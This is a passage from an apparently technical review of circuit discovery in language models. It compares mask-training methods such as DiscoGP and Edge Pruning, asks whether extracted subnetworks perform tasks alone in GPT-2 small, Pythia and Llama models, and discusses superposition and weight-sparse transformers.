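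Because the score includes the factor (e′ − e), an edge that carries the same value on the original and altered prompts scores exactly zero, however much later components depend on that value. ACDC has the same problem when it uses altered prompts. Both methods can therefore leave out edges that carry information common to the two prompts, such as the fact that a name comes next, which a subnetwork running alone would have to compute.

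Measuring the effect of setting an edge's value to zero, instead of to an altered value, would reveal these constant contributions, but it would not solve the problems of redundancy and cooperation, which come from scoring edges separately.

### Training a mask

Gradient descent can adjust all the mask entries together, so it can keep two edges that are useful only as a pair. But it makes small changes, while a mask entry has to be zero or one. The usual solution is to make each entry random during training and adjust the probability that it equals one.

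DiscoGP (Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning), the method of Yu and colleagues, gives each entry a trainable number l. They call it a logit, though it is unrelated to the logits that a language model assigns to tokens. At each training step, the method draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes a score,

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The lower the temperature τ, the more scores fall close to 0 or 1. Researchers call this random score a Gumbel-sigmoid variable. The mask entry m is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

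If a weight has logit 2 at temperature 1 and both draws are 0.5, the ratio of the draws' logarithms is 1, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0. The score is σ(2) = 0.88, so the weight stays. If instead U₁ = 0.05 and U₂ = 0.95, the logarithms are −3.00 and −0.051. Their ratio is 58.4, whose logarithm is 4.07, so the score is σ(2 − 4.07) = 0.11 and the weight drops out.

How often does it stay? The score is above 0.5 exactly when the number inside the sigmoid is positive, which means that

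log U₁ / log U₂ < e^l.

The temperature has no effect on this condition. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then −log U follows the standard exponential distribution. For two independent exponential variables E₁ and E₂, the probability that E₁ is less than c times E₂ is c/(1 + c). Setting c = e^l gives

P(m = 1) = e^l / (1 + e^l) = σ(l).

A weight with logit 2 therefore stays in 88% of draws, one with logit 0 in 50%, and one with logit −2 in 12%. The average of σ(l) over all entries is the mask's expected density, meaning the share of weights it keeps on average. This average is a smooth function of the logits, so gradient descent can reduce it when it is added to the loss, even though each sampled mask contains only zeros and ones.

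The hard cutoff at 0.5 raises another difficulty. A small change in the logit usually leaves m exactly as it was, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere and training would get no signal. DiscoGP gets round this with the straight-through estimator, which writes the entry as

m = [1(s > 0.5) − s]_detach + s.

The first term, 1(s > 0.5), is one when s is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. When the model runs, the two copies of s cancel, so m is exactly zero or one. When the software computes gradients, it treats the bracket as a constant, so the slope of m with respect to l is the slope of s, which is s(1 − s)/τ. For the two draws above, the slope is 0.105 and 0.100. A weight removed at one step therefore still gets a gradient and can return later.

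This gradient is a useful stand-in for the true slope of the loss, and training can settle on a mask that is good but not the best. The proofs of Adolfi and colleagues suggest that no efficient method could guarantee finding the best mask for every network.

### From weight masks to Edge Pruning

Researchers first applied trained masks to weights. Cao, Sanh and Rush used them in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) to ask what linguistic information a trained model contains. As Conmy and colleagues describe the method, the mask had to preserve enough information for a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to extract it. In the same year, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used weight masks to look for functional modules in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*

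Weight masks leave the connections between components largely intact, even when few weights remain. In their 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues note that such a mask removes a component from the graph only if it removes all of that component's weights, and that the remaining components stay connected to all their neighbours.

Conmy and colleagues adapted Cao and colleagues' method to whole components. They dropped the probe, trained the mask to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, and replaced the activations of removed components with activations from altered prompts. Their own greedy search did somewhat better overall than this adapted method at recovering known circuits.

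Bhaskar and colleagues then applied trained masks to edges in a method they call Edge Pruning. In an ordinary transformer, every component at a given depth receives the same running sum of earlier outputs. Once edges have their own masks, each component receives a different mixture, so the software has to store every earlier output separately, which takes a lot of memory. Edge masks alone also had trouble reaching very low densities, so they added a mask for each node. An edge is kept only if its own mask entry and its source node's are both one, so the search can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

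The loss combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty that pushes the density towards a target, which becomes stricter during training. The mask entries come from a "hard concrete" distribution, which is related to the one above. It stretches the score to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many entries are therefore exactly 0 or 1. Edges whose entries lie in between carry a blend of the original and altered values until the search rounds the mask at the end.

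Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI with 30 sentence templates. Each method kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, and all ran on Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

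EAP is by far the fastest on a small dataset, but its circuit matches the model very poorly, and adding prompts does not help. Edge Pruning takes about the same time on both datasets because the number of training steps is fixed. On this task, it matched ACDC's best results with about 2.65 times fewer edges. Its advantage was small on single-template IOI and on choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, where the simpler methods also did well.

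In a test on two Tracr models, this time with zero ablation, Edge Pruning recovered the known circuits exactly.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False and False) or True". They searched once with written instructions in the prompt and once with three solved examples instead. The circuit found with instructions kept 1,041 edges, about 0.03% of the total, and answered 79.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit found with examples kept 1,464 edges and answered 87.25% correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The search required 32 H100 GPUs.

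Neither circuit is self-contained, because the search used interchange ablation. Edge Pruning also leaves the weights unchanged, so each remaining component keeps all of its weights. The experiment shows that trained masks can work on a model of this size, but it did not test whether about 1,000 edges could do the task with everything else set to zero.

### DiscoGP: masks on weights and edges together

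DiscoGP trains one mask over weights and another over edges, and sets whatever the masks remove to zero. Fixing the whole edge mask at one reduces the method to ordinary weight pruning, and fixing the whole weight mask at one reduces it to edge pruning.

The loss has three terms, which correspond to the tests of fidelity, completeness and density. Let p_m be the output probabilities of the subnetwork and p_(1−m) those of its complement. For each prompt x, let ŷ be the answer that the full model gives, and let y₁ to y_K be the possible answers. The terms are

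L_fidelity = −Σ log p_m(ŷ | x)

L_complete = −Σ (1/K) Σ_k log p_(1−m)(y_k | x)

L_sparse = average of σ(l) over weights + average of σ(l) over edges

where the outer sums in the first two run over the prompts. The total is L_fidelity + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse, and the researcher chooses λ_c and λ_s to set how much the second and third terms count.

The fidelity term is small when the subnetwork gives a high probability to the full model's answer. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.51 when it is 60%. Because the target is the full model's answer rather than the correct one, the subnetwork also has to copy the model's mistakes.

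The completeness term is lowest when the complement has no preference among the answers. With two names, the term is 0.69 for an even split and 1.20 for a 90–10 split, whichever name is ahead. Penalising a preference for either name makes sense, because a complement that is reliably wrong must still contain information about which name is right. But a subnetwork can keep this term low, and pass the completeness test itself, by including just one essential step of a backup mechanism.

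The sparsity term averages weights and edges separately, so one of the 32,491 edges adds as much to the loss as about 2,600 of the 85 million weights. Without separate averages, the edges would have little effect on this term.

For any single entry, the terms work against each other. In the first draw above, where the logit was 2 and the score 0.88, the fidelity and sparsity gradients contain the same slope, 0.105. Ignoring completeness, the logit therefore rises if the gradient's estimate of how much keeping the weight lowers the fidelity loss is more than λ_s divided by the number of weights, and falls if the estimate is less. Researchers can add other terms to the loss, such as a penalty on overlap with a subnetwork they have already found.

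None of the terms accounts for whether the remaining edges form a connected path. Suppose head A sends its output only to head B, and the mask has cut every edge leaving B. The edge from A to B then has no effect on the answer, but it still counts towards the density. After training, Yu and colleagues therefore remove every node that has lost all its weights. They then trace the graph backwards from the output and delete any edge that does not contribute to that output.

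In GPT-2 small, the resulting subnetworks kept 93–100% of the model's performance on the chosen tasks with 1–7% of its weights and edges. However, the fidelity term always rewards more confidence in the full model's answer, even when the subnetwork is already more confident than the full model. When Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) reran DiscoGP on IOI for *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, they measured a logit difference of 8.75, more than twice the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues had found for the full model on similar prompts. The subnetwork chose the right name 93% of the time, but its probabilities were very different from the model's, with a KL divergence of 6.69. Edge Pruning, which trains on the KL divergence directly, had a logit difference of 3.62 and a divergence of 0.17 in the same comparison, but it was helped by values from altered prompts.

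### Cheaper searches

Haider and colleagues reduced the computing resources needed by putting masks on nodes instead of edges. A node can be a whole attention or MLP block, a single head, or a single neuron. Removing a block also removes everything inside it. GPT-2 small needs only 55,465 node mask entries, compared with tens of millions for a weight mask. Every later component also receives the same version of a node's output, so the software does not have to store all the earlier outputs separately.

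| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |

Node pruning used about 3 to 12 times less memory than the other methods. EAP's memory use was so high partly because Haider and colleagues loaded the whole dataset at once, which is avoidable. The time comparison is less certain. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those Bhaskar and colleagues published a year earlier, so they may come from that paper and have been measured on a different machine.

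On IOI, the method removed half of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks and 74% of the neurons in the MLPs' first layer, and the circuit still chose the right name 95.8% of the time. The method also ran on Llama 3.1-8B using a single 40 GB GPU. It produces a list of components but doesn't show which ones exchange information.

Gu and colleagues combined two existing methods, EAP and Edge Pruning. They first run EAP with a generous cutoff to discard edges that look clearly irrelevant, then run Edge Pruning on the rest, using the EAP scores to set the starting values of the mask. Syed and colleagues had already improved their results in a similar way, by running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds that Edge Pruning took alone. At a density of about 6%, the hybrid had a KL divergence of 0.188 and a logit difference of 3.42,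 compared with 0.190 and 3.48 for Edge Pruning. The generous cutoff also kept the S-inhibition heads, which EAP loses when it keeps only a few edges. These results come from one task in one small model, so the time saved may differ elsewhere.

Both of these newer methods replace what they remove with values from altered prompts, so nobody has shown that the savings carry over to self-contained subnetworks. Haider and colleagues chose altered prompts because they worry that a search under zero ablation may assemble a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. They cite earlier work that found useful subnetworks even in networks with random weights. The first stage of the hybrid method could also discard the edges that a self-contained subnetwork needs, because EAP gives a score of zero to any edge that carries the same value on both prompts.

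## Do the extracted subnetworks still perform the task alone?

The extracted subnetworks mostly still perform the task alone in GPT-2 small. Those that DiscoGP finds use a few percent of the model's weights and edges, and they do nearly as well as the full model on short grammar and name-choice tasks when everything else is set to zero. They do worse on facts that were missing from the training prompts, and a similar search gives weaker results in another model of about the same size. For models with more than one billion weights, the evidence is limited, and the results with everything else set to zero are poor.

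### DiscoGP's scores on GPT-2 small

Yu and colleagues ran each search five times per task and averaged the results. They compared DiscoGP with ACDC, EAP, and trained masks over edges alone or weights alone. They allowed ACDC and EAP more edges than DiscoGP, which should have given those two methods an advantage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with everything outside the subnetwork set to zero. The last column gives the model's score with DiscoGP's subnetwork removed. Chance is 50% on every task except PARAREL, where it is close to zero.

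| Task | ACDC | EAP | Edges only | Weights only | DiscoGP | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 83.3 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 49.9 |
| Pronoun number | 81.0 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 39.2 |
| Determiner–noun | 85.3 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 51.7 |
| Same, irregular noun | 62.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, with adjective | 82.4 | 83.5 | 50.3 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 45.3 |
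| Same, with both | 50.2 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 45.3 |
| IOI | 51.6 | 58.3 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 49.2 |
| PARAREL (training prompts) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 0.6 |

On indirect object identification (IOI), DiscoGP's subnetwork kept 1.79% of the weights (about 1.5 million) and 2.03% of the edges (about 660), and it always gave the right name. ACDC's circuit kept all the weights and 2.45% of the edges, but it did little better than chance. On the six agreement tasks, DiscoGP's subnetworks scored between 95.1% and 99.7% with 0.19–1.58% of the weights and 1.7–6.2% of the edges. The smallest weight mask, for plain determiner–noun agreement, kept about 159,000 weights.

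ACDC and EAP are designed to find edges that matter while the rest of the model is running, not subnetworks that work alone. Their scores also vary a lot. EAP's edges reach 95.3% on pronoun number, so the most important edges are sometimes enough to perform the task, but they clearly are not enough on IOI and PARAREL.

Most of the complements score close to chance, as expected. The exception is the pronoun number complement, which scores 39.2%. It may still carry some information about the answer, since it is wrong more often than right. Or it may prefer the same pronoun everywhere, which would give a score below 50% if that pronoun is the right answer less than half the time.

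The low scores in the edges-only column probably come from a poor search rather than a need for weight masks, because later work found edge masks that do the task. Chen and colleagues used DiscoGP's method to train masks over edges alone, from a range of random starting points. On determiner–noun agreement with an adjective, their worst run scored 91.7%, and no run kept more than 2.5% of the edges. Yu and colleagues' edges-only search scored 50.3% and kept 7.1% of the edges.

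### What a perfect score on IOI leaves open

In the IOI templates that Yu and colleagues list, the repeated name always comes first, so the right answer is always the second name, as in "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A subnetwork could score 100% by copying the second name without checking which name was repeated.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing the two name orders equally. In 20 runs from different starting points, their edges-only subnetworks scored between 99.7% and 100% while keeping 2.5–3.5% of the edges. A rule based on position would have scored 50%. This is better evidence than the original 100% that a small part of GPT-2 small can do IOI alone, although it applies to subnetworks that keep all the weights in their remaining components.

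Yu and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.020 between DiscoGP's subnetwork and the full model on IOI. Their 2024 preprint, which has the same IOI figures, explains that they compared probabilities only over the candidate answers, so the low value does not show that the subnetwork matches the full model over the rest of the vocabulary. The restricted comparison would account for much of the gap between 0.020 and the 6.69 in Haider and colleagues' rerun, where accuracy was also lower, at 93%.

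The search also never masks the embedding and unembedding layers, so the subnetwork that runs "alone" still has the model's complete trained vocabulary. The densities leave these layers out, although the token embedding table by itself holds about 25 times as many parameters as the IOI mask keeps.

Every task in the table involves predicting a single next token, and all but PARAREL have only two answer choices. We therefore cannot tell from these scores whether a subnetwork could write a sentence or keep track of anything over several steps.

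### Facts the mask was not trained on

The PARAREL average of 93.1% comes from the prompts used to train the masks. Yu and colleagues also tested each of the 12 subnetworks on held-out prompts for the same relation, and the average score was 77.6%. They had already discarded prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, so the full model would score 100% on both sets, while the subnetworks get more than a fifth of the held-out facts wrong.

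| Relation | Training prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Manufacturer | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Native language | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| Capital | 91.1% | 69.2% |
| Headquarters location | 89.8% | 62.5% |
| Capital of | 94.6% | 57.7% |

Yu and colleagues expected a gap because earlier work had traced individual facts to a handful of neurons. If recalling Ottawa and recalling Lima depend on different weights, training a mask on prompts about Canada would not favor keeping the weights for Peru. Agreement and IOI follow rules that apply to every prompt, and they describe no comparable gap for those tasks.

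The pattern across relations fits this explanation. There are only a few continents, so a subnetwork can get many new prompts right by learning roughly which continent is likely. This would help less with capitals, because nearly every capital is the answer to a different question. The relation with the lowest held-out score also had the fewest prompts, 234 before filtering, so the size of the training set may have contributed.

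For factual recall, the subnetwork partly stores the facts it was trained to keep, so calling it the part of GPT-2 small that "knows capitals" would overstate the result. The 2024 preprint reported 98.5% on test prompts for this task, but the later figures, which are much lower, supersede it.

### The same search with averages

Yu and colleagues repeated the IOI search with mean ablation. DiscoGP again reached 100%, with 2.14% of the weights and 2.49% of the edges. If the averages contributed much to the subnetwork's performance, the search should have been able to keep fewer weights and edges, but it kept slightly more. The difference is small and could come from the search settings, so it is only weak evidence that the averages help little on IOI.

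The comparison with ACDC under mean ablation is unreliable. Yu and colleagues list ACDC's accuracy as 51.6% and its edge density as 2.45%, the same as in the zero-ablation test on IOI. The row's other two results, a KL divergence of 0.120 and a complement accuracy of 41.4%, match ACDC's results on the hardest agreement task. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how ACDC's circuit performs under mean ablation.

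### A weaker result in Pythia-160M

Chen and colleagues also ran the edges-only search on Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small and therefore the same 32,491 edges. On IOI, the subnetworks from 20 runs averaged 80.1% accuracy with 7.1% of the edges. In GPT-2 small, half as many edges gave almost perfect scores. Across all the tasks, which included agreement and completing Python docstrings, searches that started from random masks gave subnetworks with an average accuracy of 80–94% and 3–7% of the edges.

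Completeness was also worse in some cases. With the pronoun-gender subnetwork removed, Pythia-160M still answered 65.5% of the prompts correctly, so part of the mechanism was probably outside the subnetwork.

Part of the lower accuracy may come from the full model's own mistakes. Adding weight masks might also improve accuracy, as it did for several tasks in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Still, the difference is large for two models so close in size and design. Other circuits from Pythia models collapse under zero ablation, so GPT-2 small may be an unusually favourable case.

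### Bigram subnetworks

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) studied a much simpler function, bigram prediction, which is defined for any text. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it gives "York" a high probability after "New" regardless of the earlier words. Chang and Bergen searched for weights that make such predictions when all the others are set to zero.

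They used continuous sparsification, which trains a number m for each weight and multiplies the weight by σ(m/τ). Unlike DiscoGP, it makes no random draws. Every m starts at zero, so each weight is initially multiplied by 0.5. The temperature τ is divided by 1.001 at every step, which pushes each multiplier toward 0 or 1, so that each weight is either removed or kept. Suppose τ starts at 1 and a weight's m is 0.1. The multiplier is at first σ(0.1) = 0.52. After 5,000 steps, τ has fallen by a factor of about 148, and the same m gives σ(14.8), which is almost exactly 1. An m of −0.1 gives almost 0.

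The loss for a text x is

cross-entropy between P(x) and the masked model's predictions + λ × average mask value

where P(x) is the bigram distribution and λ sets the pressure to remove weights. Chang and Bergen trained the masks on English web text for eight values of λ, in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights and in three sizes of GPT-2. They left the embeddings, unembeddings and layer normalisation outside the mask.

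Chang and Bergen measured success by the correlation, across tokens in a text, between surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) under the subnetwork and under the true bigram model. The best subnetwork in every model reached a correlation above 0.95. The full models reached only 0.58–0.74, because they also use the earlier context. For closer study, Chang and Bergen picked the sparsest subnetwork whose correlation was within 0.04 of the correlation they got without any pressure to remove weights.

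| Model | Weights in mask | Weights kept | Share kept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 million | 0.90 million | 1.07% | 0.952 |
| Pythia-160M | 85 million | 7.24 million | 8.52% | 0.953 |
| GPT-2 large | 708 million | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 |
| Pythia-1B | 805 million | 1.38 million | 0.17% | 0.959 |

Correlations level off at roughly 10 million weights whatever the model's size. Those weights make up a smaller share of larger models, but the share is below 0.2% only in the two largest. The result is also less exact than it looks, because a correlation ignores constant errors. If a subnetwork's surprisals were all two units too high, the correlation would still be 1.

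The first MLP contains more of the kept weights than any other component. In Pythia-1B, 82% of the kept weights are in MLPs and 18% are in attention layers. Few are in the query and key matrices, which makes sense because bigram prediction doesn't require information from earlier tokens.

The subnetwork's first layer, like the full model's, also turns the vectors away from the embedding of the current token and towards the form that predicts the next one. Chang and Bergen measured this by fitting a linear map from each layer's vectors to the model's final vectors and taking the median angle by which the map rotates them. In Pythia-160M's subnetwork, the first layer cut that angle from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each block had much weaker effects.

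When run alone, the subnetwork produces locally plausible nonsense. For example, the subnetwork from GPT-2 large continues one prompt with "The first round and the best way to the best possible." Removing the subnetwork from the full model does far more damage than its size suggests. GPT-2 large then outputs only line breaks, whereas removing a random set of weights of the same size has almost no effect on the model's loss. The model therefore depends on these weights, but removing them disrupts its text in general, so the result does not show that they only predict bigrams.

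A control experiment weakens the claim that the mask search found a subnetwork created by training. Chang and Bergen replaced all of Pythia-1B's weights with random numbers, except for the trained embeddings and unembeddings, and trained a mask on the result. The masked model reached a correlation of 0.986, against 0.987 for the fully trained model. When the embeddings were also random, the correlation was 0.896. The masks in these runs were not trained to be small, and such masks usually keep about half the weights, so the runs do not show that 0.17% of a random network would be enough. They do show that a mask search can build a bigram predictor from untrained weights if the embeddings are good. Pythia-1B's embeddings and unembeddings, which the mask does not cover, hold about 200 million numbers, roughly 150 times as many as the subnetwork.

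The bigram subnetwork's overlap with a subnetwork found by a different search is better evidence that its weights have a role in the trained model. Chang and Bergen trained another mask to imitate Pythia-1B's own predictions with as few weights as possible. It kept 0.93% of the model's weights, including 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

### Models above one billion weights

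Keep-only tests with zero ablation are rare at this scale. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues ran one in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 1.2 and 3.2 billion weights. The task was to label texts in Indonesian and four regional languages as positive, negative or neutral. The circuits contained an average of 63 of the smaller model's 512 attention heads and 53 of the larger one's 672.

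They switched off every head outside the circuit and measured how much of the full model's accuracy remained. For comparison, they repeated the test keeping the same number of heads, chosen either at random from outside the circuit or for having relevance scores close to zero. The table shows averages over the five languages.

| Heads kept | 1B, averages | 1B, zeros | 3B, averages | 3B, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
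| Circuit | 89% | 57% | 91% | 64% |
| Random | 62% | 55% | 62% | 52% |
| Near-zero relevance | 61% | 44% | 62% | 70% |

When the outputs of the removed components are replaced with averages, the circuit performs much better than the other heads. When they are replaced with zeros, it barely beats random heads in the smaller model, and in the larger one it does worse than heads that supposedly have nothing to do with the task. Even these scores may overstate how well the circuit works, because guessing among three equally common labels is right a third of the time. If the full model were right 60% of the time, guessing would "retain" 56% of its accuracy.

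The circuit heads matter to the full model. When they were set to zero, the 1B model lost 35% of its accuracy, against 19% for random heads, and the 3B model lost 16%, against none for random heads. Nur'aini and colleagues consider this the more informative test, because setting heads to zero fits poorly with a search that measures each head's deviation from its average. This is a reasonable defence of using the circuits as targets for further training, which was their intended purpose, but it does not show that the circuits are self-contained, particularly as all the MLPs stayed on throughout.

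Their search also chose heads under mean ablation. DiscoGP succeeded under zero ablation after training for it, so a similar search might also find a working subnetwork in these models. The results are evidence only against these particular sets of heads.

The choice between zeros and averages matters much less in removal tests on larger models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 41%, while using averages reduced it by about 36%. Nearly all of the model was still running, as in Li and Subramani's removal tests.

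*All for One* (2025) restricts the movement of information instead of selecting weights. Its subgraph of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lets the last token collect information from the other tokens in only some of the layers. The subgraph preserved performance on many of eight arithmetic tasks. On A − B + C it kept only a little over 0.3 of Llama-3-8B's performance, but the full model solved fewer than 30% of those problems. These results help show when the model moves numbers between tokens. They provide little evidence about how small a working part can be, because the arithmetic could still use any of the remaining weights.

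Self-contained subnetworks with a few percent of the weights have been found only in small models, the largest being Pythia-1B, which has a bigram subnetwork. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in the larger CodeLlama-13B, but those circuits were not self-contained because they depended on values from altered prompts.

### A mask does not make the model smaller

In all of these mask experiments, researchers only simulate running the subnetwork alone. They load the full-size model, multiply the unwanted parts by zero and run it. Whether the result could be turned into a smaller network depends on where the zeros are.

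In GPT-2 small, the first matrix of an MLP has 3,072 neurons with 768 incoming weights each. If a mask keeps a random 2% of these weights, an average neuron keeps about 15, and the probability that a given neuron loses all 768 is 0.98^768, or about two in ten million. Every neuron almost certainly keeps at least one weight, so the matrix keeps its full dimensions. Storing only the surviving weights and their positions saves space, but ordinary matrix multiplication takes as long with zeros as with other numbers, and routines that skip zeros work poorly on irregular patterns.

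Removing a whole neuron deletes its row from the first matrix and its column from the second, and the smaller MLP gives exactly the same output as the masked one. The same applies to a whole attention head and its four matrices. Removing a dimension of the residual stream takes a slice out of every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Edge masks save nothing unless a component loses all its connections. They can make the model slower, because each component needs its own version of the residual stream.

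In a 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues count each MLP, and the query, key, value and output parts of each attention head, as separate nodes.

| Mask for IOI | Accuracy | Weights kept | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered weights | 98.4% | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| Whole heads and MLPs | 99.2% | 71.1% | 83.9% |
| Weights and edges (DiscoGP) | 100% | 1.8% | 17.3% |

A mask over whole heads and MLPs, the kind that would actually shrink the network, left 71% of the weights in place on one task, and 68% and 73% on the others. Removing the masked parts would therefore reduce the network's size by about 30%, not the 98% that masks over scattered weights suggest.

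DiscoGP's joint mask falls in between. On IOI it emptied more than 80% of the nodes, which could be deleted. How much this shrinks the model depends on which nodes are left, because an MLP in GPT-2 small has 24 times as many weights as a head. An edges-only version of the search kept all 12 MLPs for IOI, which together hold two thirds of the maskable weights. On factual recall, even the joint mask left 81% of the nodes in use. The masks that Haider and colleagues trained over blocks and neurons have a more suitable shape for shrinking a network, but they need values that the full model computes on altered prompts.

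Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, pruned Llama-3.2-1B to get a smaller model that only had to predict Python code. They estimated how much each MLP neuron and each residual-stream dimension mattered for code and removed the least important. The loss rose quickly even when they removed few neurons, but further training on Python brought it back down. After roughly 5,400 steps, a model without half its neurons and a fifth of its residual-stream dimensions matched the original's loss of about 1.3.

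For a given size and amount of training data, pruning a model and retraining it worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But which parts were kept hardly mattered. A model pruned at random reached a loss of 1.301 after the same number of steps. The performance evidently came mostly from the retraining, rather than from a part that could already do the task.

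Michaud and colleagues suggest that the features needed for Python are spread across the whole network. Their ranking may also have been too crude to find a better set, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might find one. For residual-stream dimensions, the logarithms of the estimated and true effects of removal had a correlation of only 0.05, so the ranking of those dimensions was close to random.

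Task-specific subnetworks can be useful in practice if a system is trained to select them. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025), a trained predictor uses a description of the task to select one subnetwork for all of that task's inputs. These subnetworks beat an ordinary model with 3 billion weights on every dataset in the comparison, without extra training for each task. The experiment did not test whether the rest of the model could also do the task, so it provides no evidence that the ability is confined to the selected subnetwork.

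## Can a model be trained or rewritten so that its parts come apart?

A model can be trained or rewritten this way to some extent, though most of the evidence comes from small models. Training a model with nearly all its weights at zero makes the circuits for simple tasks about 16 times smaller, but it takes a very large amount of computing. Researchers have also rewritten an ordinary model's weights as a sum of simpler pieces. In one small model, the pieces that process CSS (the language that controls how web pages look) still predict CSS fairly well when everything else is removed, but they do badly on other languages. Both methods are used because the computations in an ordinary model do not correspond to its individual heads, neurons or weights.

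### Why heads, neurons and weights are poor places to cut

The main reason is superposition, in which a layer stores features as overlapping directions. In a made-up example with two neurons and three features, the directions could be these:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. When B is active, the dot product is 1 for B and −0.5 for each of the others.

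Suppose we want to remove B and keep A and C. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves A intact, but B and C both become (−0.5, 0), so later layers can no longer tell them apart. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes A and leaves B and C easy to distinguish. No choice of neurons removes B alone. Cutting the weights that read from neuron 2 doesn't help either, because each of them carries both B and C. It works better to subtract the part of the activations that lies along B's direction, which need not match any neuron. B's score then falls to zero, while A and C keep 75% of theirs.

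Attention heads pose a similar problem, because one head can do several jobs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads and found directions with different roles. Along one direction, names such as "Mary" scored about 3.5 on average and action words such as "went" scored about −4.4. Another direction responded almost only to the first token of the text.

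One job can also be spread across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) studied how a small model attends to the tokens just before the current one. A single interaction between a query direction and a key direction produced much of this attention, and it was spread across most of the heads in the layer. To preserve that interaction, a mask over heads would have to keep all of those heads, along with everything else they do.

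### Training with most of the weights at zero

One remedy is to train a model in which features have less reason to overlap. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then steadily reduced the share over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still received gradients, so a weight could return if an update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

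A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Spreading a feature across many dimensions would use up scarce connections, so training favours giving each feature one or a few dimensions of its own. Most of these models also have more room for features, with a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

One part of the model, a table with a score for every pair of tokens, stays dense. It adds the bigram statistics directly to the output, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. Chang and Bergen isolated this bigram function in ordinary models.

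Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits at a much finer level than heads and MLPs. Each node is a single number: an MLP neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value, or one dimension of the residual stream where a layer reads from or writes to it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, in which a neuron reads from one dimension and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges. These edge counts are not comparable with those for GPT-2 small, where an edge carries a whole vector.

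Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the right continuation depends on whether a variable defined earlier holds a set or a string. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to jointly minimise the task loss and the number of nodes kept, then took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

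Every removed node stays fixed at its average over the whole training set, so the circuit can run alone but is not strictly self-contained. The averages come from Python code in general rather than the task's own prompts, so they should contain less information about the task than the averages Wang and colleagues used for IOI. The procedure also gives the circuit some help by fitting a scale and a shift to its final logits, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

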